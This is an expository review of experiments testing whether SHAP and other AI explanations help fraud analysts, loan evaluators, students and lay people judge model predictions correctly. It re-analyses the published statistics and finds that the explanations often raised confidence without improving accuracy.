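Even when people look at an explanation, it may not affect what they decide. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had 16 hospital staff accept or decline six suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without a brief reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". With reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Staff generally liked the reasons, but accepted about as many suggestions with them (4.50 on average) as without (4.44). Some of the extra viewing time was presumably spent just reading the additional line of text. The staff were also thinking aloud, which may have made them read it more carefully than they would at work.

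## Checking alerts with and without SHAP

Many organisations use a classifier as a filter. It raises an alert about a suspicious payment or an unusual scan, and a person decides whether the alert is correct or a false alarm. SHAP looks well suited to helping with that decision because it lists the reasons for each alert.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) pointed out that the existing evidence for SHAP came from other tasks. In one earlier study, SHAP had significantly improved people's ability to predict a model's output (forward simulation). In others, including Lundberg and Lee's, it had matched human intuitions about a simple model better than other methods. These results don't show whether SHAP helps a person judge if an alert is right.

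### Three ways SHAP might help

Weerts and colleagues' first hypothesis was that people who see SHAP explanations judge alerts more accurately than people who see only the confidence score. An explanation can lead an analyst to doubt an alert based on an odd reason, or to consider a sensible reason they had overlooked. The benefit should therefore depend on how reasonable the explanation is.

They also expected SHAP to save time on cases with many features. An analyst could check the few features that mattered most and decide sooner whether they made sense. But a false alarm can have a sensible explanation too, and the analyst might then accept the alarm more quickly.

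The last hypothesis was about mental effort. People can hold only a few items in working memory, so a list of the most important features may make a long record manageable. With a short record, SHAP might increase the effort, because the analyst has to read the explanation as well as the few facts in the record.

### Ten alerts, before and after SHAP

For their first experiment, Weerts and colleagues trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course then judged ten alerts, which were people the model predicted earned more than $50,000. For each alert, the students saw the person's five features, the model's confidence score and its average score, and decided whether the prediction was right. They then judged the same person again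 with a SHAP chart added.

The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which ignores the answers that stayed equally right or wrong and counts the changes in each direction:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here b is the number of answers that went from wrong to right, and c is the number that went from right to wrong. The published statistics imply that b was about 74 and c about 62, out of 978 pairs of answers. The test statistic is then 121/136, or 0.89. If changes in both directions were equally likely, we'd see a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time. About 86% of the answers did not change with SHAP, and the rest got worse nearly as often as they got better.

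### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference can mean that SHAP has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Weerts and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that SHAP changes accuracy by at least five percentage points and checks whether the data contradict this. Since SHAP could help or harm, the test needs two calculations:

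$$z_1=\frac{d-0.05}{s}\qquad z_2=\frac{d+0.05}{s}$$

The observed difference d and its standard error s, a measure of how much d would vary by chance, were both about 0.012. If SHAP really raised accuracy by five points or more, a result this low would be very unlikely (published z = −3.20). If SHAP lowered accuracy by five points or more, a result this high would be even less likely (published z = 5.27). We can therefore reject both possibilities.

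With about 40 answers instead of 978, the standard error would have been about 0.06. The same observed difference would still not have been significant in the ordinary test, but the values of z would have been about −0.6 and 1.0, too close to zero to rule out a gain or loss of five points. Equivalence is therefore a stronger finding than the lack of a significant difference.

The experiment doesn't rule out a gain of three percentage points, which could matter in practice. For a bank whose analysts check 10,000 alerts a month, it would mean 300 more correct decisions. The statistical calculation also treats the 978 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from 102 students and only ten alerts. SHAP might work better or worse on other alerts.

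The order was fixed and, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, no group answered twice without explanations. A second look alone might have improved some answers, but people may also have stuck to their first answers, which would hide a real benefit of the explanations.

A more serious gap is that Weerts and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not error detection. Suppose all 74 improvements came from students accepting correct alerts they had first rejected, and all 62 new mistakes came from accepting false alarms they had first rejected. SHAP would then have made students accept 136 more alerts, with almost no change in accuracy. The real pattern was probably less extreme, but equivalence in accuracy doesn't rule out a rise in over-reliance.

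In a separate round, the students rated their mental effort on five alerts without SHAP and five different alerts with it. Their ratings averaged 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it on a nine-point scale, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a point or more. However, the researchers had first dropped two of the SHAP alerts because students rated them as much less demanding than the others. If SHAP made those two easier, dropping them removed the benefit the test was meant to detect. The records also had only five features, so by the researchers' own reasoning SHAP was unlikely to reduce effort.

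### A second experiment with more features

In the second experiment, a random forest used 13 features to predict whether pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools would pass mathematics. The 57 participants were mainly graduate and PhD students with a basic knowledge of SHAP. In a crossover design, one group judged the first set of alerts with SHAP and the second set without it, and the other group did the reverse, so nobody judged the same alert twice.

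Weerts and colleagues also measured how reasonable the explanations were. Before the main experiment, they had 20 students rate whether each feature value made the outcome more or less likely, then correlated these ratings with the SHAP values. In most cases, the model was right and its explanation agreed well with the students' ratings.

SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, but this result is much less informative. The estimated effect was 0.12 in log-odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.96. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and taking the exponential of a log-odds effect gives the factor by which the odds change:

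$$e^{-0.71}\approx0.49\qquad e^{0.96}\approx2.6$$

So the interval runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. For someone who is right 60% of the time without SHAP, the odds are 1.5, and SHAP could put their accuracy anywhere from about 42% to 80%. This experiment alone can't exclude a sizeable benefit or harm.

That interval applies only to an explanation with zero agreement with human intuition, because the statistical model let SHAP's effect vary with agreement. Most explanations had higher agreement. The estimate of whether SHAP helped more when its explanations were more intuitive was even less precise, so the experiment could not settle the part of the first hypothesis that depended on reasonableness.

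Unexpectedly, participants tended to be less accurate on cases where SHAP agreed more with human intuition, whether or not they saw the SHAP explanation. This result (p = 0.026) rests on only 14 cases and missed the threshold of 0.005, which the researchers had set because they were running many tests. The model and the participants may have been making the same mistakes, in which case an explanation that matched the participants' intuition would not have helped them notice that it was wrong.

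Participants rated their effort 0.27 points higher with SHAP, but this difference was not significant either. The interval extended to 0.65, so the second experiment does not confirm the earlier finding that any difference was below half a point. The time data did not meet the statistical model's assumptions, even after the researchers transformed them, so the second hypothesis remained untested.

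### What the students relied on

After the first experiment, groups of students discussed the ten alerts and wrote 22 reports on how to tell correct alerts from false alarms. They mentioned the person's features most often, then the confidence score. When an explanation was intuitive, they took it as evidence that the prediction was correct. When it wasn't, they typically adjusted the confidence score in their heads. One group thought a score for a prediction of high income was too low because SHAP showed that a capital gain had lowered it, when it seemed that a capital gain should have raised it. Explanations rarely reversed the students' opinions. The students wrote the reports after the experiment, so they may not have described what they did during it.

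In the second experiment, participants gave their reasons straight after each decision. Weerts and colleagues searched these replies for features that people mentioned much more often with SHAP or without it, and found five cases where SHAP seemed to have affected the reasoning:

| Feature | SHAP value | Replies that mentioned it without SHAP | Replies that mentioned it with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
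| Absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 29 |
| Previous failures | 0.05 | 5 of 20 | 11 of 25 |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 | 8 of 27 |
| Absences (another pupil) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 22 |
| Paid mathematics classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 16 |

Searching many words will turn up some large differences by chance, but all five went in the same direction. SHAP seems to have drawn people's attention to features they would otherwise have neglected, as the first hypothesis predicted, but this did not make people measurably more accurate.

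### The confidence score as a rival

SHAP may have added so little partly because the students used the confidence score. The screen already showed the average score and the score for each case, so the SHAP chart added only how each feature had moved the score.

Weerts and colleagues were concerned that the students relied on the score, because raw scores are often poorly calibrated. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes 20 income predictions chosen so that the scores were well calibrated. Four of the ten low-confidence predictions were wrong, compared with two of the ten high-confidence ones. The score can therefore be used to decide which group to check first, but it can't identify which four low-confidence predictions are wrong, so an explanation could still help.

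Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both kinds of evidence with crowd workers, also on census income. They expressed confidence as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. They had checked that these scores were well calibrated, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones. Seeing the score helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right. A local explanation could in theory do the same, since it may show no strong reasons for an uncertain prediction. Zhang and colleagues found no perceivable effect of this kind, though they acknowledge limitations in their explanation design. Although the score led to better-placed trust, that alone did not make the final decisions more accurate, perhaps because participants knew too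 little that the model didn't.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy proposed a different use for SHAP in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019). Their display finds past cases with SHAP values similar to those of the new alert and shows their true outcomes, which SHAP values alone don't include. If most of those cases were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert.

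To estimate how well it might work, the researchers simulated a user whose confidence in an alert is the share of similar cases that were truly positive, with closer cases counting for more:

$$c=\frac{\sum_j y_j/d_j}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to past case j, and $y_j$ is 1 if that case was truly positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the closest case, at distance 1, was a false alarm, and two others, at distances 2 and 4, were fraud. The user's confidence is (0.5 + 0.25)/1.75, or about 0.43, although two of the three cases were fraud.

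On three datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, this simulated confidence was usually better than the model's own score at ranking true alerts above false ones. On census income data, it did worse on average. Four of the bank's fraud analysts rated the display's usefulness at 5.6 out of 7, but the researchers did not test whether it improved anyone's decisions. A real user might read the display less consistently than the simulated one.

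### Later tests on alerts and risk scores

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, including census income and real card payments. They saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values. The versions differ in how they fill in features that the formula treats as unknown.

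None of the versions significantly improved accuracy. The odds ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and the standard errors do not rule out effects of some size. One version had a ratio of 1.04, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.71 to 1.52, which would change 70% accuracy to anything from about 62% to 78%. The researchers did not report an equivalence test, so the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues still gives the tighter bound, though it tested only students on ten alerts.

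The new study also provides evidence on decision time, which the 2019 experiments could not. The estimated median time was 0% to 16% longer with an explanation. The card-payment records had 54 features, so SHAP had more chance to save time than it would on a short record. The analysis adjusted for participants getting faster with practice.

Three of the eight versions of the explanation raised the odds that a participant would report higher confidence by 49% to 58%, while another raised them by only 2%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The worry is reasonable, but they did not report whether participants accepted more wrong predictions. Automatic scores did not predict which versions people found clear. Participants were least likely to call the version with the best deletion score clear.

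Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, did separate right advice from wrong. Participants judged whether short news items were true, saw the AI's advice and judged them again. When the advice was wrong, their final answers agreed with it about 61% of the time, whether they saw only the prediction or also a SHAP display. Participants shifted towards wrong advice less often when the SHAP values were revealed one at a time, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

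*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a contrary result. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students classified simulated security alerts with four kinds of display. Accuracy was 65% with only a confidence display and 82% when participants could also open a short written reason. If this result holds up, a readable reason may help where a chart of numbers doesn't. Perceived workload also rose, from 37.5 to 49.6 on a 100-point scale.

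Each participant judged only four alerts with each display, so each percentage comes from 96 decisions. The reported F of 18.4 for the differences between displays looks too large. With four right-or-wrong answers per person and display, these averages would give an F of around 3 under ordinary chance variation. Rajhans, who works for a security company, describes the design advice based on these results as preliminary.

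Practitioners have reported a similar preference for text. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts found its SHAP charts slow to interpret because they had to know what each feature meant. After the developers added summaries written by a language model, analysts said they could form a first hypothesis about an alert more quickly. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that traced a path between transactions than to lists of features. Neither paper reports whether analysts made more correct decisions, and the food-photograph experiments showed that preferences can be misleading.

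Other recent experiments measured decisions but changed several things at once. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) gave 13 non-experts an assistant that selected relevant information about network alerts and used SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack. It did not recommend an answer. Accuracy improved by 21.1% and checking time fell by 24%, but much of this may be due to the selected information rather than SHAP.

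*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a larger trial, in which 167 security analysts each checked 25 emails. One group saw the AI's verdicts and reasons. Another saw the emails in the same order but with no mention of AI, and a third saw them in random order. The experimenters deliberately included wrong verdicts to study the analysts' diligence. This design can separate the benefit of a better order from the benefit of the AI's advice, but it can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdicts.

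## Fraud analysts: one setting, two experiments, different conclusions

Most participants in the SHAP experiments on alerts were students or other volunteers, and the researchers had trained many of the models themselves. Two experiments on online payments used professional fraud analysts and a model that a large retailer already relied on. Jesus and colleagues ran the first in 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues, four of whom had worked on that experiment, ran the second with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. They describe their conclusion as drastically different from the earlier one.

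### The payments that reach an analyst

The retailer's model is a random forest that scores each payment's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag. They can see the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.

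The score is of limited help to analysts because the system has already handled the payments with very high or very low scores. Analysts see only middling scores, with no recommendation to accept or reject, so error detection has no exact equivalent here. The closest measure is the share of frauds that analysts catch. An explanation in this setting gives the reasons for an uncertain score.

### The 2021 experiment

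Jesus and colleagues took payments from the review band and sampled them so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 payments using only the data, 200 using the data and the score, and then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations came from LIME, from a version of SHAP for tree-based models, and from TreeInterpreter, another feature-attribution method for such models. All three used the same display, which listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

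| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

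Someone who approved every payment would have been right about half the time, and analysts with the score did little better. Jesus and colleagues called the fall in accuracy from 62% to 51% significant, but they used a significance threshold of 0.10. The p-value was 0.08, which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The mix of cases also explains part of the fall in accuracy. The published rates imply 92 frauds among 200 payments in the data-only stage and 104 among 196 in the score stage. Because the analysts approved most payments in both stages, the larger share of frauds lowered accuracy in the score stage. If exactly half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, the same rates would give accuracies of about 60% and 53%, a gap of 7 points instead of 11.

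Analysts were 5.5 to 8.7 points more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, mostly because they declined fewer legitimate payments. Jesus and colleagues report that this improvement was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 paper attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations, an error that remains in the peer-reviewed 2024 version of their paper.

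Jesus and colleagues also conclude that explanations speed up decisions significantly. But they compare against the data-only stage, so the speedup includes any time the score saved. Explanations made no significant difference to speed compared with the score alone.

The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features, and the most similar pair, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, shared 53%. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide faster, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between methods. If such different lists lead to similar decisions, their content may not matter much, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

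### A design closer to the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues set out four requirements for testing whether an explanation is useful in practice. Participants should do the real task, and success should be measured by what the organisation wants to achieve. The data should come from the setting itself, and the participants should be people who do the work. Finally, to support sound conclusions, the experiment needs enough cases, the right comparison groups and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty.

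They argue that every earlier study falls short of at least one requirement. The experiment with anaesthesiologists had no arm with predictions alone, so it failed on inference. The 2021 fraud experiment had the necessary arms, but they criticize its artificial share of frauds and its use of accuracy, which treats a mistake on a $20 payment the same as one on a $2,000 payment.

In their own experiment, 15% of the payments were fraudulent, which matched the actual rate. The analysts reviewed 500 payments they had not seen before in each of seven arms. These were the original five arms and the two placebo arms, one with random features and one with irrelevant ones. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or, as in their daily work, escalate it to a senior colleague. In every arm, they answered the same questions about their confidence and the available information.

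### What a wrong decision costs

To measure success in the retailer's terms, Amarasinghe and colleagues devised percent dollar regret. This is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\sum_i\bigl[D_i(\beta+\delta\lambda)+A_i\,\alpha\bigr]v_i}{\sum_i L_i(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

The value of payment i in dollars is $v_i$. $D_i$ is 1 if the analyst declined a legitimate payment, $A_i$ is 1 if the analyst approved a fraudulent one, and $L_i$ is 1 if the payment was legitimate. Each is otherwise 0. The other symbols describe the consequences:

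- λ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of the current payment. The researchers set it at 3.
- β is the probability that a declined customer gives up on the purchase instead of paying another way, set at 0.5.
- δ is the probability that the retailer loses the customer's future business, set at 0.1.
- α is the cost of an approved fraud as a multiple of its value. It covers the refund, the lost goods, the card processor's fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

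Suppose an analyst reviews 21 payments of $100 each, 20 legitimate and one fraudulent. The analyst declines one legitimate payment and approves the fraudulent one. With a fraud cost of 3, the wrongly declined payment costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, and the approved fraud costs 3 × $100 = $300. Perfect decisions would have been worth 20 × (1 + 3) × $100 = $8,000, so the regret is 380/8,000, or 4.75%. If the fraudulent payment had been $500, the regret would be 19.75%, but accuracy would still be 19 out of 21.

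The formula needs an α of +3 because it adds up losses. Amarasinghe and colleagues give α as −3, which makes sense as revenue, since an approved fraud of $100 brings in −$300. But with −3 in the formula, the example would have a regret of −2.75%, as if approving the fraud had made money. The published results also fit only +3. If all payments had the same value, the error rates in the score arm would imply a regret of about 9.1% with +3 and −4.3% with −3, and the published figure is 8.9%.

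With these values, approving a fraud is 3.75 times as costly as declining a legitimate payment of the same size. Declining a payment is therefore less costly on average once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%, even if the payment is probably legitimate. The researchers chose the values from data and conversations with the analysts after the experiment, and report that their findings held when they varied the values.

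### Slower and more confident

| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
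| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Accuracy alone does not show the analysts' value to the retailer. Approving every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any arm. But it would also let every fraud through, and if all payments had the same value, the regret would be about 13%. The analysts' regret was lower than that in every arm.

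The score raised accuracy by almost six points (p = 0.03) but made no appreciable difference to regret. Analysts with the score declined fewer legitimate payments but caught about the same share of frauds, and missing a fraud costs more than declining a legitimate payment.

The score also saved 28 seconds per payment. That figure includes the time senior analysts spend on escalated payments, and the researchers assumed that a senior analyst takes ten minutes and always decides correctly. Escalations fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the ten-minute assumption.

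Adding a real explanation to the score did not significantly improve regret, accuracy, frauds caught or escalations. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP (p = 0.01), an increase of almost a third, and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). About six of the 16 seconds came from slightly more frequent escalation, and the analysts presumably spent the rest reading and thinking.

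The analysts still felt better informed. They were sure of their decision 12% of the time with only the data and 24% with the score, and explanations raised that by more than ten percentage points. They also rated the available information more highly.

The placebos produced much the same regret and accuracy as the real methods. With placebos, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much worse than in the arms with no explanation, even though they could still see the data and the score. So the analysts could tell a sensible list of reasons from a useless one, but the sensible list didn't measurably improve their decisions.

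### Why the conclusions differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the two experiments' different conclusions to the changes they made in the design. They made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which changes mattered, but the published figures allow some checks.

Accuracy depends heavily on the share of frauds, so a difference in that share could explain why the results disagree. Applying the 2021 rates to a mix with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of 77% with data only, almost exactly what the later experiment found. With explanations, accuracy becomes 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 83% in the later experiment. With the score alone, it becomes 72%, compared with 82%, so most of the remaining disagreement is in the score-only arm.

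That arm was also odd because, in 2021, the three analysts agreed no better than chance on the payments they all reviewed when they had the score (kappa was −0.02, compared with 0.41 for data only). Jesus and colleagues acknowledge that this set was small and that they could not control how difficult the payments were. A harder batch or bad luck could have made the score look harmful, and any explanation added to it would then have looked helpful by comparison.

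This check assumes that analysts would catch the same share of frauds regardless of how common fraud was. They might behave differently if they noticed that half the payments were fraudulent, but there is little sign that they did. In 2021 they declined only about a quarter of payments when they saw only the data, and in the later experiment they declined 22%.

The new measure of success doesn't explain the disappointing result for explanations either, since explanations didn't improve accuracy in the later experiment. The choice of measure matters more for judging the score, which looks valuable when judged by accuracy but makes little difference to regret. Analysts escalated only a few percent of payments, so the option to escalate probably affected the times more than the accuracies.

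The two experiments also disagree less than the later paper suggests. Neither found that analysts who already had the score were significantly more often correct when they also saw an explanation. The estimated gain in accuracy fell from between five and nine points in the earlier experiment to roughly zero in the later one, which also found evidence that explanations made analysts take longer. In the earlier paper, Jesus and colleagues had already concluded that popular explanation methods have a worse impact than desired.

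### Did explanations make analysts miss frauds?

In the later experiment, analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with real explanations, which should worry a retailer. With fraud at 15% and payments of equal value, this ten-point drop would add about 1.3 points to regret.

The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect it reliably. With 500 payments and 15% fraud, each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so the fall amounts to roughly eight more missed frauds per arm. Combining the three real methods gives a rough 95% interval from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 3. An experiment would need about 380 frauds, or 2,500 payments, in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall at the usual 5% significance level.

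This is a disadvantage of the realistic design. Half the payments in Jesus and colleagues' experiment were fraudulent, so each explanation arm had about 150 frauds, even though the experiment used fewer payments. By contrast, their analysts caught a slightly higher share of frauds with explanations (26% to 31%) than with the score alone (25%).

The order of the arms makes the drop even harder to interpret, because the analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations and the placebos last. They approved 81% of payments with the score alone, 83% with SHAP and about 86% with each placebo. They also caught fewer frauds with the placebos, and only 30% with the placebo that showed irrelevant features. Analysts who were getting tired, or had become used to approving payments, would produce this pattern whatever explanations they saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that some of the extra time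 analysts spent with SHAP could also reflect the novelty of seeing any explanation.

There were also only three analysts. They were the whole team available for this deployment, so the results are relevant to this retailer. A regression that adjusted for differences between the analysts and for the value of each payment gave almost the same slowdowns for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. But results from three people can't show how analysts elsewhere would respond, or whether a novice would gain more than an expert.

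In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted to see how the highlighted features matched past decisions, which is similar to Weerts and colleagues' proposal to show similar past cases for fraud alerts. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to direct them to the relevant information, instead of adding another list to read. They said they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment did not give them.

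### Better results with loans

Explanations have done better in field experiments on lending. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators decide whether to approve applications. They varied how complex the information was, whether evaluators worked with the machine, and whether they saw explanations. Decisions improved significantly when evaluators had both explanations and a large amount of information, and gender bias fell. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators engage more deeply and reconsider their judgements.

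Another field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, deals more directly with error detection. Lu described it in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The researchers varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Those who saw them did not override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override. The improvement came from a fairly small number of decisions in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Working together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, and did better than either alone. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

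This is the mechanism Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped for, and it appeared with the intended users doing their real job. Lu didn't quantify the benefit in the interview, so we can't compare it with the extra time the fraud analysts spent.

A difference in the tasks may explain why loan evaluators benefited and fraud analysts did not. The loan algorithm was highly accurate and made a recommendation, so reasons that didn't fit together were a sign that the recommendation might be one of its rare mistakes. The fraud analysts saw only payments the model was unsure about. We would expect a middling score to come with a mixture of red and green features, so the mixture doesn't distinguish a fraud from a legitimate payment. The amount of information is a less convincing explanation, because the fraud analysts also had plenty of information.

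Studies with lay participants on credit decisions have given mixed results. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. One group saw a description of all the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which features it had used and how they affected the outcome, and one of these groups also saw the exact decision rule.

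Fuller explanations made people worse at noticing faulty reasoning. In one case, the algorithm rejected an applicant without considering their £280,000 income. Of the people who saw only the description of the data, 51% challenged the decision, compared with about 31% of those who also saw the rule. When the algorithm used a wrong fact about the applicant, more than 90% of each group noticed. People who saw the fuller explanations were four to six points more confident in challenging wrong decisions.

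Belton and colleagues suggest that a visible rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule was sensible. The same habit might explain why visible coefficients made people less likely to correct the price of an apartment with three bathrooms. But every group had an explanation of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better with none.

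*OpenHEXAI* (2024) reports a better result for SHAP on a public set of German credit records. Unaided participants were right 50% of the time. Participants did better than both unaided people and the AI alone when they saw SHAP or integrated gradients, but not when they saw only the AI's predictions. SHAP also led to the least over-reliance of the methods tested on this dataset, but to the most on another. A lender therefore couldn't assume that the benefit would carry over to another kind of decision.

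People may also misjudge how useful an explanation is. The fraud analysts became more confident with explanations that did not measurably help them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports the opposite mistake among participants who acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000. In a secondary experiment, they undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. In the main experiment, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. When participants did see such an explanation, they were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money. A measure based only on profit would count that as a worse decision, even though the explanation gave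 them information they cared about.

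## Diagnosis: explanations shown to clinicians and lay people

Fraud analysts and loan evaluators make the same kind of decision every working day, but medical AI also reaches people who have never made a diagnosis, because anyone with a phone can photograph a mole and ask a program what it is. These people may have none of the training a doctor uses to judge the program's explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on clinicians and lay people. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, repeats the preprint's main figures for lay people.

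### Lay people judging moles

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical backgrounds judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They had first studied the usual warning signs, such as an irregular border. Each person judged 12 images from a pool in which half were melanomas. The researchers chose the 12 images so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two.

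They randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The basic display showed the prediction and its confidence score. The others added a GradCAM heat map, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a few bullet points of text. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, and others saw it from the start.

The text came from GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. After the classifier made the diagnosis, GPT-4V received the photograph and the diagnosis, with an instruction to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. It had no access to the classifier's calculations, so its text did not describe the classifier's reasoning. It would have written the same sort of text if the classifier had relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

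With the AI's help, people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction. The AI mainly reduced false alarms, since accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on harmless moles but only half a point on melanomas.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each display. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which physicians did a harder task.

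| Display | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

### Why the results need splitting

Anyone who looked only at the first column of figures would choose the text for lay people. But the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. The overall change is a weighted average of the two:

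$$\Delta=a\,\Delta_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where a is the share of predictions that are right. For the text, ten-twelfths of 13.4 minus two-twelfths of 21.1 gives 7.7.

Compared with the basic display, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away a further 6.5 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 2.9 points with this AI. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would be worse than the basic display at accuracies below about 58%. A developer who changes the model therefore can't assume that the displays will rank in the same order.

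One kind of mistake may also be worse than the other. Over 100 images, participants shown the text gave about four more correct answers where the AI was right and about one fewer where it was wrong. The text therefore does more harm than good if being misled by a wrong AI is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Talking someone out of a correct suspicion of cancer could easily be that much worse than worrying them about a harmless mole, although some of the AI's errors were false alarms.

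An experiment that includes only correct advice can't detect any of this, because anything that makes people agree with the advice more often, including a placebo, will raise their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot that used only correct advice, and the researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications.

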